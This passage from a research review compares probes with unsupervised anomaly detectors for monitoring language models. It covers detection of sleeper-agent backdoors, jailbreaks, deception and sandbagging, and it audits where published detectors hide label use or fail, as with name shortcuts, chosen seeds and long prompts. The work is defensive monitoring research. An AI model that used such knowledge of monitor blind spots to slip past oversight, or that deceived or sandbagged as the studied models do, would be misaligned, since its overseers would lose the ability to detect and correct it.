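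The simplest version used two texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers built a difference-in-means probe from the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer, with its direction pointing from "yes" to "no". The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave more than 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviors.

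The researchers also ran several controls. On a model without the backdoor, the direction did not separate the two groups of prompts. Probes built from questions with no clear or relevant answer mostly did much worse, but probes built from simple factual questions, where one of the two answers was plainly false, reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which shows how far apart the two groups of prompts were. No defender could have used that direction, because finding it takes labeled anomalies.

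In the middle layers, the two groups also separated along the first principal component of the coding prompts' activations, which can be computed without labels. The post concludes that various methods could probably have detected the difference. The post therefore gives no evidence that probes beat unsupervised detectors. It also warns that the training that inserted the backdoor may have caused the large difference. A model that became deceptive on its own might not show such a difference.

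Later tests support that caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models with several kinds of backdoor. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. The probe's mean AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models.

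Some backdoors were easier to detect than others. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 when the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and from 0.26 to 0.57 when it made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text. This may be because questions about harm and honesty have more in common with harmful compliance than with a wrong sentiment label. The pattern has exceptions, such as an AUROC of 0.16 on one model for a backdoor that produces unsafe advice.

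The later study shows that the 99% may not carry over to a new model. It doesn't refute the earlier study, because the two used different models and different ways of inserting backdoors. Similarly, the misconception probe that Johnston and colleagues tried on the quirky models was much weaker than the Anthropic probe that inspired it.

Mahmoud and colleagues report better results for their own classifier, with mean AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81. It uses SAE features that they found by comparing a backdoored model with a clean one on prompts containing the trigger. According to the paper, they trained it on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others, although the averages include the training backdoor. A model's developer could do the same by planting a backdoor in a spare copy. But this requires a clean copy and a known trigger, which the yes/no questions don't require. That difference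 in access may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

In this second case, the probe should be trained on whatever examples the defender could have written in advance, and unsupervised detectors should be given the same normal data. Someone who didn't help write the training examples should write the test anomalies. Otherwise the test only shows that the probe detects the kinds of anomalies that the writer of its training examples had already thought of.

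### A third-party model with a possible hidden trigger

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger knows much less about it than the model's developer does. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes such a defender. It can read the model's activations and has about 200 clean prompts from its expected use. It has no clean version of the model to compare with, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. The paper also lists what each rival defense requires, such as a second model or permission to edit the weights, and other comparisons would benefit from such a list.

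This defender can't have labeled examples of triggered prompts. The researcher can still report a probe trained on such examples as an upper reference point, but should mark it as unavailable to the defender. Its lead over the other methods shows how much knowing the trigger would improve detection.

A defender who has only clean data can still train some supervised probes. Anyone can ask a model whether it is a helpful AI, so the defender could build a probe from generic questions like that one. A fair comparison includes such probes alongside density and dictionary detectors, because leaving them out would make the unsupervised methods look like the only option.

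### A first occurrence that must be caught at once

In some settings, one missed case is a disaster, so the defender needs to catch an anomaly type the first time it appears. Johnston and colleagues connect this requirement with online detection. No labeled example of that type can exist yet, and the defender can't wait for a batch of similar inputs.

The defender may still have labels for other anomaly types and can train a probe on them. The fair comparison is between online detectors fitted to trusted data and probes trained on other anomaly types or on substitute labels. No method may use examples of the tested type for training, tuning or choosing a threshold. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident. A researcher who tries 20 layers and reports the one that best separates the test anomalies has used labels the defender could not have, even if the detector was fitted without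 them.

### Repeated incidents that the defender can learn from

When single incidents do limited harm, the defender can collect them and improve the detector over time. In this case, the comparison can include offline detectors. It can also include probes, because investigators gradually label the incidents.

The comparison should cover the whole period, including the incidents that happened before anyone had a label. Suppose a new type of incident occurs four times a week for ten weeks. At the same false-positive rate, a density detector catches half of the incidents throughout. A probe catches 10% of them until the defender retrains it on confirmed cases, and 90% afterwards. If the defender retrains it after three weeks, the probe catches about 26 of the 40 incidents and the density detector catches 20. If the defender retrains it after seven weeks, the probe catches only about 14. In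 both cases, a test on the last three weeks alone would show the probe catching 90% of incidents and the density detector 50%.

Someone also has to notice an incident before it can become a label, so the retrained probe may keep missing the kinds of incidents that nobody notices. An unsupervised detector can flag inputs for investigators to check, and their findings give the probe its first labels. For this defender, the useful comparison may be between a probe alone and a probe that gets its first labels this way.

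| Case | What has already happened | Examples the defender could have | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring misuse | Many similar cases | Past misuse, red-team examples, ordinary traffic | Labels for every method that can use them; test on later misuse, or misuse from other people or in other forms |
| Known concern with no real examples | Nothing yet, but the defender can describe the danger | Synthetic examples, substitute labels, ordinary traffic | Probes trained on examples written in advance against unsupervised detectors; test anomalies from an independent source |
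| Third-party model with a possible hidden trigger | Unknown | Clean prompts, generic questions | Unsupervised detectors against probes whose labels require no knowledge of the trigger |
| First occurrence | Nothing of this type | Trusted data, labels for other anomaly types, substitute labels | Online detectors against probes that have never seen the tested type |
| Repeated incidents | Some incidents, which investigators confirm over time | Unlabeled traffic, then a growing set of labeled incidents | Offline detectors against probes that the defender retrains; score the whole period |

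### The dispute over synthetic labels

The better a defender can invent labels, the less the cases without real examples matter. One view is that a defender can nearly always invent them, so denying the probe labels would be artificial. Anyone who can describe a danger can have a language model write thousands of examples of it, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did. People can also write examples of dangerous actions by the model itself. The Anthropic post mentions an earlier proposal to train "coup probes" on human-written examples, such as attempted takeovers by an AI. Even a defender with only a vague worry can write a few yes/no questions.

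The opposing view is that synthetic labels cover only what someone thought of. The Gemini results contain evidence for both views. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts after training on short ones. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, an attention probe missed only 1.3%. The team could produce the missing examples once it knew about the gap, but a defender who had not thought of long prompts would have had a monitor that was nearly useless on them.

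Synthetic labels seem less reliable when the anomaly lies in the model's intentions rather than in the text. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on the monitored model's own responses with probes trained on off-policy data (responses that model did not produce). Probes for behavior evident in the text performed well, but probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were fragile when the subject matter changed.

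The problem is even harder when nobody planned the behavior. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies models that became better at convincing people of wrong answers after training on human feedback, although their developers had not intended this. Probing methods that detect deliberately built deception, such as backdoors, did not generalize to these unintended cases.

A more basic problem is that the synthetic labels may be wrong, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A sleeper agent may only be following a conditioned reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes,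 so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. To tell these cases from strategic deception, a researcher would have to vary the situation and check whether the behavior depends on what the other party believes.

The argument also applies to unsupervised detectors, because a researcher still needs correctly labeled examples of deception to find out whether such a detector works. Without them, researchers can't support a claim that either method catches strategic deception.

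On current evidence, the first view is stronger for misuse by users, because the danger is visible in the text and probes trained on synthetic examples have worked on inputs from real red-teamers. The second view is stronger for deception by the model itself, since the best result for substitute labels comes from models with deliberately inserted backdoors.

A direct test would have one team write its synthetic examples and finish its probe before another team collects the anomalies. If the probe beats unsupervised detectors at the same false-positive rate, even on anomaly types its makers never listed, then withholding synthetic labels is artificial. If it wins only on the listed types and an unsupervised detector does better on the rest, then comparisons without anomaly labels address a real need. Showing that the probe fails would not be enough to support the second conclusion. For example,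 some probes failed on unintended misleading answers, but a density detector might have missed those answers too.

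## Counting the labels each method uses and giving every method the same number

After deciding which labels the defender could have, the researcher finds out which labels each method uses. Papers often call a detector unsupervised because its final fitting step used only normal data, but anomaly labels may still have influenced the trusted set, the features or the settings. To audit a method, the researcher checks whether each of these would have been different if nobody had known which examples were anomalous.

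### Where labels enter

A trusted set may be clean because of its source, like the easy questions in the quirky-model task, or because someone removed the anomalies. Suppose 1% of 10,000 logged prompts are anomalous and a reviewer removes them all. This leaves 9,900 trusted prompts and produces 100 labeled anomalies. Fitting a density detector to the 9,900 prompts makes use of those labels, so a probe in the same comparison should have the 100 anomalies as training data.

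The benefit of labels can be large. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detection methods on 57 datasets, most of them tables of numbers rather than text. The unsupervised methods learned from training data that still contained anomalies. When the team repeated the anomalies up to six times in both the training and test data, their median AUROC fell by about 16%. The supervised methods, which had all the labels in this test, hardly changed.

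Selecting features can also use labels. If a researcher picks sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by comparing known anomalies with normal inputs, the method is supervised, even if its score is only the sum of those features' activations. Every anomaly in the comparison counts as a label.

Choosing settings such as the layer can also use label information. A detector that is useless at every layer has a true AUROC of 0.50, but on a test set of 50 anomalies and 50 normal inputs, chance gives each measured AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.06. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best one will report an AUROC of about 0.62 on average, if the errors at different layers are independent. Neighboring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the 0.62 drops to about 0.53, but the choice of layer still depends on the labels.

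### A detector with 800 malicious references

The audit has to look past the final fitting step, as the jailbreak detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) shows. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists "zero jailbreak training data" among the detector's properties. MTK stores a reference set of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. For each new prompt, at each layer, it sorts all 1,600 references by distance and computes the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then learns the pattern of these ranks across layers for benign prompts and flags prompts that deviate from it.

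Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, wrote the average rank at layer $\ell$ in a form that shows where the labels go:

$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $k$ is 10, and $m_j$ is the number of malicious references that are closer to the prompt than its $j$-th nearest benign reference. If the ten nearest benign references are all closer than every malicious one, the rank is 5.5. If 200 malicious references are closer than all ten, it is 205.5.

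Without malicious references, every $m_j$ in the formula is zero, so every prompt gets a rank of 5.5 at every layer and MTK's isolation forest has nothing to learn from. The forest trains only on benign prompts, but all its information comes from the contrast between the two labeled groups.

The claim about training data is still true in a narrow sense, because the malicious references are plain harmful requests, while a jailbreak disguises such a request. The references are therefore labels for a related concept, and most defenders could get them from public datasets. The problem is that Zhang and colleagues also used the claim to decide which methods to compare, leaving out rivals such as JBShield because they need jailbreak prompts for calibration. That rule is reasonable for a defender who has no jailbreak prompts, but a reader who sees only the heading "zero" will not guess that the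 winning method had 800 labeled malicious examples.

The benign references also use labels. A quarter of them are harmless prompts that contain alarming words, which the team added to reduce false alarms. These came from OR-Bench, a collection of such prompts that also supplied some for testing. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied both some of the malicious references and the requests behind the test jailbreaks. The paper states that the references and the test data come from different datasets, but this does not match its list of sources. An auditor would check whether any individual request appears in both the references and the test data.

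### Changing the references

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much the malicious references matter by replacing some of them. Of the 800 references, 600 came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless text for safety training. The team replaced 200 of these 600 with examples resembling SAA, one of the twelve jailbreak families in their test, none of them taken from the test prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. After each change, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that MTK detected, averaged over three reference sets.

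| Model | SAA: original references | SAA: ordinary replacements | SAA: SAA-like replacements | Other 11 families: original | Other 11 families: ordinary | Other 11 families: SAA-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.727 |
| Vicuna | 0.011 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.492 |
| Mistral | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.472 | 0.417 | 0.095 |

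On Llama-3, SAA-like references raised the TPR for SAA from 0.002 to 1.000, while ordinary replacements left it at 0.002. The contrast was the same on Vicuna. The scoring method did not change, so the improvement came from the 200 labeled SAA-like examples, as one would expect with a supervised method.

The improvement came with a drop in average TPR for the other eleven families, from 0.785 to 0.727 on Llama-3 and from 0.563 to 0.492 on Vicuna. The loss on Llama-2 probably has little to do with SAA, because ordinary replacements caused a slightly larger loss there.

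The pattern doesn't hold on Mistral. SAA-like references slightly lowered the TPR for SAA there and cut detection of the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. Two variants of these references did no better, and one reduced the TPR for SAA to zero. This may be partly because SAA prompts already stood out on Mistral, where they have more malicious references among their nearest neighbors than ordinary benign prompts do. On the other three models they have fewer, so they look unusually harmless until SAA-like references surround them. The released Mistral version also takes prompts and references from layers one block apart, which may contribute. Whatever the cause, extra labels can make a detector worse.

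A few errors in the reference set can also affect the results. On Llama-2, three malicious references were formatting errors from the source dataset, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 versions of the detector, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these errors in the reference set (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered that AUROC much more than replacing other references did, so some of the detector's apparent ability to detect SAA came from these three errors.

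### The seeds

The released MTK code has a separate random seed for each model. The seed determines the reference set, the sample of test prompts and the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the code with seeds 0 to 49, added the released seed where it fell outside that range, and ranked the runs by mean AUROC. The released seed came second on Llama-2 and first on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

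If the seeds were chosen arbitrarily, the chance that each of the four would rank in the top two of 50 would be about 1 in 390,000. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer why these seeds were chosen, and the reason can't be determined from the ranks alone. But selecting seeds by rank requires labeled attacks to rank them on. Those attacks belong in the label count, whether they are the test attacks or a separate validation set.

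The mean AUROC varied little between seeds, so the choice of seed cannot have changed the headline result much. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the best of 50 seeds would be about 0.02 above the average. Results for single families can depend heavily on the seed. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA was 1.000 with the released seed, but the median over the 50 seeds was 0.303 and the range was 0.000 to 1.000. The team found the same range when they kept the test prompts and the forest fixed and redrew only the references. They caution that this variation did not always exceed what a different sample of test prompts would cause.

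Zhang and colleagues report averages over three runs, with standard deviations close to zero, but runs that share a reference set would not show this problem. A comparison should redraw the references many times and report the spread, just as it should refit a probe on many samples of training labels.

### The same labels for both

When a method uses hidden labels, the simplest fix is to train a probe on the same labels. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the 1,600 MTK references and chose its layer by cross-validation on those references alone. The table gives the mean AUROC over the twelve jailbreak families.

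| Model | MTK | Linear probe trained on MTK's references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 0.938 |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 0.889 |

MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models, so its advantage there does not come from having more labels. This comparison is more informative than the original one, in which MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack, but the seven other methods did not include a plain linear probe on the same references. The result is still open to doubt because MTK ran with its released seeds and because the ranking depends on the metric. When false positives were limited to 1%, the probe caught more attacks on three of the four models.

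### The label-budget curve

Comparing methods at a single label count only shows which works best for a defender with that many labels. The best method with 1,000 labeled anomalies may not be the best with ten. Researchers can instead score every method at several label counts, such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 labeled anomalies, and plot the results so that readers can find the count that fits their own case. A typical published table compares a probe trained on 1,000 anomalies with a detector that used none, so it gives only one point on each method's curve, and the two points are at different label counts.

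The budget is the total number of labeled anomalies a method may use for anything, including references, feature selection and tuning. All methods get the same normal data and use activations from the same token positions and layers, unless the choice of layer is part of the tuning. Each larger set of labels should contain the smaller one, so that differences along the curve come from the number of labels and not from a lucky sample. Researchers should repeat the whole procedure with many samples, especially at budgets of 1 and 10, where a single odd example can decide the result. They should also report how many labeled examples come from each anomaly type, because ten examples of one type provide different information from one example each of ten types.

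The rule about normal data is easy to overlook. Detectors usually get a large trusted set, while probes often get equal numbers of anomalous and normal examples, so a probe with ten anomalies may see only ten normal inputs. The earlier mathematical example, with $d$ dimensions and anomalies shifted by $\delta$, shows what this costs. A difference-in-means probe that uses the known normal mean learns its direction from the average of $n$ labeled anomalies alone. The normal examples no longer add noise to the direction, and the AUROC becomes approximately

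$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2d/n + 2\delta^2}}\right)$$

The term $2d/n$ replaces the $4d/n$ of a probe trained on $n$ pairs, so the trusted set is worth as much as doubling the number of labeled anomalies. For $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 3$, the curves are:

| Labeled anomalies | Mahalanobis distance | Probe with equally few normal examples | Probe with the full trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
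| 0 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The last column could also describe a density detector that has received labels. If the covariance is not the identity, the natural extension is to score an input by its position along $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar{x}_a - \mu)$, where $\bar{x}_a$ is the average labeled anomaly and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the trusted set. This score combines a density detector's description of normal data with a probe's direction, so the two kinds of method differ little once both may use the same data.

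Tuning is equal when each method tries the same number of settings, say ten, and any labeled anomalies used to choose between them count toward the method's label budget. With ten labeled anomalies and five-fold cross-validation, each validation fold has only two, so the choice of layer is very noisy. With one, none is left for validation. At budgets of 0 and 1, researchers should fix the settings in advance or choose them using only normal data. Han and colleagues used every method's default settings, which applies the same rule to all methods but favors those whose defaults happen to suit the data.

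### What a detector can do with a few labels

Leaving the detector's score unchanged at every budget, as in the Mahalanobis column, would also be unfair, because a defender with ten labeled anomalies would use them. The simplest option is to choose the layer, the type of distance or the number of neighbors based on the labels. If a known anomaly activates three SAE features that are rare in the trusted set, the detector can give those features more weight while still counting all other new features. A researcher can also feed the detector's score into a small classifier along with other inputs.

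A further option is semi-supervised training, in which a method learns from unlabeled data and a few labels together. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced a method of this kind, Deep SAD, and tested it mainly on images. It builds on an unsupervised method that trains a neural network $\phi$ to map data close to a fixed center $c$ and uses the distance from $c$ as the anomaly score. Given $n$ unlabeled inputs $x_i$ and $m$ labeled ones $\tilde{x}_j$, Deep SAD minimizes

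$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\rVert^2\right)^{\tilde{y}_j}$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The label $\tilde{y}_j$ is $+1$ for a normal input and $-1$ for an anomaly, and $\eta$ sets how much the labeled data count. For an anomaly the exponent turns the squared distance into its inverse. A known anomaly at a squared distance of 0.25 adds 4 to the sum, and one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.25, so training pushes known anomalies away from the center. Simply subtracting the squared distance did not work, because the network could lower the loss without limit by sending anomalies ever further out.

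Deep SAD is useful for a label-budget curve because the same method covers every budget, including $m = 0$, where the second sum disappears and the method becomes the unsupervised one. It also doesn't assume that anomalies resemble each other. A classifier learns the region where the known anomalies lie, while Deep SAD only learns to keep them away from the center, and an anomaly of an unknown type may still end up far from it. A researcher could use Deep SAD here by training a small network on the language model's activations, but the published results do not show how well that would work.

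### What a probe can do with none

An ordinary probe can't be trained at a budget of zero. Researchers can leave its result blank there, as in the table above, or enter 0.50, the score from guessing. They can also train it on substitute labels, such as the yes/no questions about being a helpful AI. Those examples are not anomalies and don't count toward the budget, but the write-up should list them separately, next to MTK's harmful requests.

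In the offline setting, a researcher can also train the probe to distinguish the trusted set from the unlabeled batch under test. Both contain normal inputs, so if those are alike, the probe can only learn what the anomalies in the batch have in common. If the normal inputs differ, for example because the batch contains newer topics, the probe will learn that difference too and flag harmless inputs.

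### Budgets in older anomaly detection research

Han and colleagues drew curves of this kind in 2022 by labeling between 1% and 100% of the anomalies in each training set and leaving the rest of the data unlabeled. With 1% of the anomalies labeled, the semi-supervised methods had a median AUROC of 0.76 and the supervised methods 0.61. With 5% labeled, the medians were 0.81 and 0.73. Most semi-supervised methods needed 1% of the anomalies labeled to beat the best of the 14 unsupervised methods, while most supervised methods needed 10%. With many labels, the semi-supervised and supervised methods performed about equally well.

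These budgets are percentages of the anomalies in the training set, so the number of labels depends on the dataset. One percent is ten labels if the training set has 1,000 anomalies, and one label if it has 100. Counts are more useful to a defender, who knows how many incidents have been recorded but not how many went unnoticed.

The team also made artificial anomalies of four types, on which methods that used labels often did worse than unsupervised ones. For local anomalies, which lie just outside their immediate surroundings, the local outlier factor beat almost every method that used labels, even when all the anomalies in the training set were labeled. The one exception needed labels for more than half of the anomalies to beat it. Han and colleagues suggest that local anomalies have little in common, so a few labeled examples are little help in detecting the others. For anomalies that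 form a cluster, a few labels were enough to beat every unsupervised method.

They conclude that knowing the anomaly type can be more useful than having some of the labels. But the researchers picked the best unsupervised method for each type by scoring all 14 on labeled anomalies. A defender would have to guess the anomaly type correctly to choose the local outlier factor beforehand. No unsupervised method was significantly better than the rest in the overall comparison, so there is no safe default. For a label-budget curve to be fair, the researcher has to choose the zero-label detector before seeing the results.

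### SAE features with equal labels

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison between probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and probes on raw activations trained on the same labels. They tested whether the SAE probes learn more from the same examples, which seems plausible if the features correspond to real concepts. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

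For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, trying ten settings for each. They chose the best classifier on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. If SAE features are useful, the test score should go up. They note that trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, instead of selecting on validation data, could have made SAEs seem better than they were.

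With plenty of data and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
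| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 levels, from 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations; 300 test examples each | Often worse than logistic regression |

In some of these conditions, SAE probes scored best on validation data for up to 40 datasets but still did not raise the average test score. For label noise and covariate shift, where validation data would be misleading, the paper compares one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

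An SAE feature can have a sensible description and still encode something narrower. In one covariate shift task, the probe had to recognize whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French texts. It responded to the English phrase and not at all to its French translation.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced some of the disagreement with their own results to the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. An SAE probe that took each feature's highest value over all tokens won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, against a baseline that still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% after the team added a baseline that also reads all tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. More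 than half of the apparent advantage came from the extra tokens, so a fair comparison needs to equalize the tokens each method reads as well as the labels.

The audit applies to this study too. The team used layer 20 because the ordinary classifiers did best there, which favors the baselines. It also chose how many features the SAEs and the probes should use based on average test scores on the same datasets, which favors the SAEs. Each choice applied to all 113 datasets, so neither is likely to explain the result. A more serious limit for anomaly detection is that the rarest class made up 5% of the examples, far more than many real anomalies would.

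One contrary result comes from a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. A very simple classifier may be less able to learn the mistakes in its labels. A small share of wrong labels may not matter much anyway. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the median AUROC of semi-supervised and supervised methods by less than 2%.

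### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each of the 113 tasks, the researcher names a concept and trains a probe to detect it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to lose here, because a reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information than the activation itself. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher hasn't named. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can train an SAE on headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. The paper reports that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE did.

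The reply sounds promising for anomaly detection, since an unknown anomaly is by definition one nobody has named. It is also right about the scope of the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested only supervised probes, and a finding about SAE features used with labels is not direct evidence about a dictionary detector that uses no labels.

Neither of the paper's main positive examples requires the SAE to pick out one abnormal input among thousands with no hint of what is wrong. In the headline study, the concept was unknown, but every headline came with a number based on its clicks, and the method used those numbers to select features. The equivalent for a monitor would be using the SAE to find what anomalies have in common, given a set of inputs already labeled as anomalous or normal. That could help investigators understand an incident, but it needs labels and so belongs on the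 supervised side of the comparison. In the other example, which looks at the concepts a language model uses when it adds numbers or writes a rhyme, the researchers chose the prompts themselves and studied the active features.

Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature does little harm in discovery, because researchers can check the concept afterwards by annotating the texts directly, but causes errors immediately in detection. This counts against SAEs as monitors, because a monitor has to detect. The "living room" feature, for example, would be good for suggesting an idea but would make a poor monitor.

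Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence on whether discovery needs an SAE. They used SAE features to find an unexpected flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The most useful features responded to punctuation, and the AI texts turned out to end more often with a period and the human ones with a space. They then showed that logistic regression could have led them to the same flaw, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text. This weakens the claim that SAEs are special, but the test is less convincing because the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they tried the baseline. They also concede that an ordinary probe gives a single direction, while an SAE can point to several separate features.

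Johnston and colleagues found that counting never-seen SAE features succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance. This is the closest evidence so far on monitoring without labels. If a dictionary revealed unknown concepts that are hidden in raw activations, the two methods' results should have differed on more tasks.

A fair test of whether SAEs help find unknown anomalies would give every method the same number of labels. Suppose three analysts can each read and label 200 inputs from the same traffic. Inputs that turn out to be normal also count toward this limit. The first analyst reads the inputs with the most previously unseen SAE features, along with descriptions of those features. The second reads the inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distance, and the third reads a random sample. Each analyst then trains the same kind of ordinary probe on their labels, and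 a researcher tests the three probes on later traffic. If the first analyst's probe performs best, SAEs help find unknown anomalies, even if an ordinary probe then detects them.

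## A comparison without anomaly labels: the quirky-model experiments

Without labeled anomalies, a researcher can compare unsupervised detectors with each other on equal terms. The research group EleutherAI did this with the quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains one kind of name and follow a faulty rule when it contains another. The group compared density detectors and dictionary detectors on the same trusted data, and measured how much a detector gains from seeing the unlabeled test batch.

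### The name shortcut

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets. They designed the faulty rules to resemble plausible mistakes. In the hemisphere dataset, for example, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, and in the sentiment dataset he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

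Their anomaly detector used the outputs of linear probes rather than the activations themselves. At each layer, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions to predict whether the correct answer was true or false. They then collected each prompt's probe outputs from all layers into one list of numbers. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of that list from the lists for Alice's easy questions. This method needed true/false labels but no labeled anomalies.

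The detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Its mean AUROC was 0.94 with logistic-regression probes and 0.95 with the best kinds of probe. It was nearly perfect on most datasets and weaker on three (authors, SciQ and capitals) where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed little.

These results from 2023 have a serious flaw, because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomaly contained "Bob". The fitting data had no prompts with "Bob", but the detector could still succeed by responding only to the absence of "Alice". A plain text search for the name would have had an AUROC of 1.00. The detector's 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything related to the faulty rule.

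### The repaired design

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names, and kept the trusted and test data apart in three ways.

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Names | First 4 Alice-like names | Last 12 Alice-like and last 12 Bob-like names |
| Questions | From the training questions | From the evaluation questions |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |

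Every name in the test is now new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly. With this change, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B stayed the same or fell on every dataset except modular addition, often by a lot. This supports the suspicion that the earlier detectors had used the name.

Even with this repair, a detector could respond to the model's recognition of a name's group instead of the faulty rule, because the language models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and learned which group each belongs to. The paper reports AUROC separately for questions on which the two rules agree and disagree, which helps a little. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.750 when the rules agree and 0.712 when they disagree, so it did not depend on the answer being wrong. A detector of the model's mode should show this pattern, but a detector of name groups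 would show it too.

The text of the names alone was probably not enough for the detector to separate the two groups. On three datasets, Llama never properly learned the faulty rule, and Mahalanobis distance performed near or below chance even though the names were the same as in the other datasets. A stricter control would fine-tune a model to treat the two groups differently in some harmless way, such as by formatting its answers differently. If the detector flagged that difference just as strongly, it would be detecting the name group.

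### Online and offline access

Johnston and colleagues and EleutherAI's first blog update on the project both use "offline access" to mean that the detector may also use the test inputs for fitting, without anomaly labels.

In the second update, EleutherAI described offline access differently, writing that an offline detector has easy normal and easy quirky examples in training. Such examples existed, since the data included a separate set of easy questions with Bob-like names. A detector fitted to the test batch sees the same names and questions it will be scored on, while one fitted to easy examples has to generalize to hard ones. EleutherAI also didn't specify whether the quirky examples were labeled, in which case the detector would be supervised. The paper and the first update agree, so their definition is probably right, but some doubt remains about the offline result for Llama, which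 the second update discusses.

The best offline detector uses the quantum entropy score, from work on finding poisoned training images by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*. In EleutherAI's version, the first step is to rescale all activations so that the trusted data have variance 1 in every direction. If the test batch has a much larger variance in some direction, the batch contains something there that the trusted set lacks. The score of a rescaled activation $\tilde{x}$, measured from the trusted mean, gives such directions more weight:

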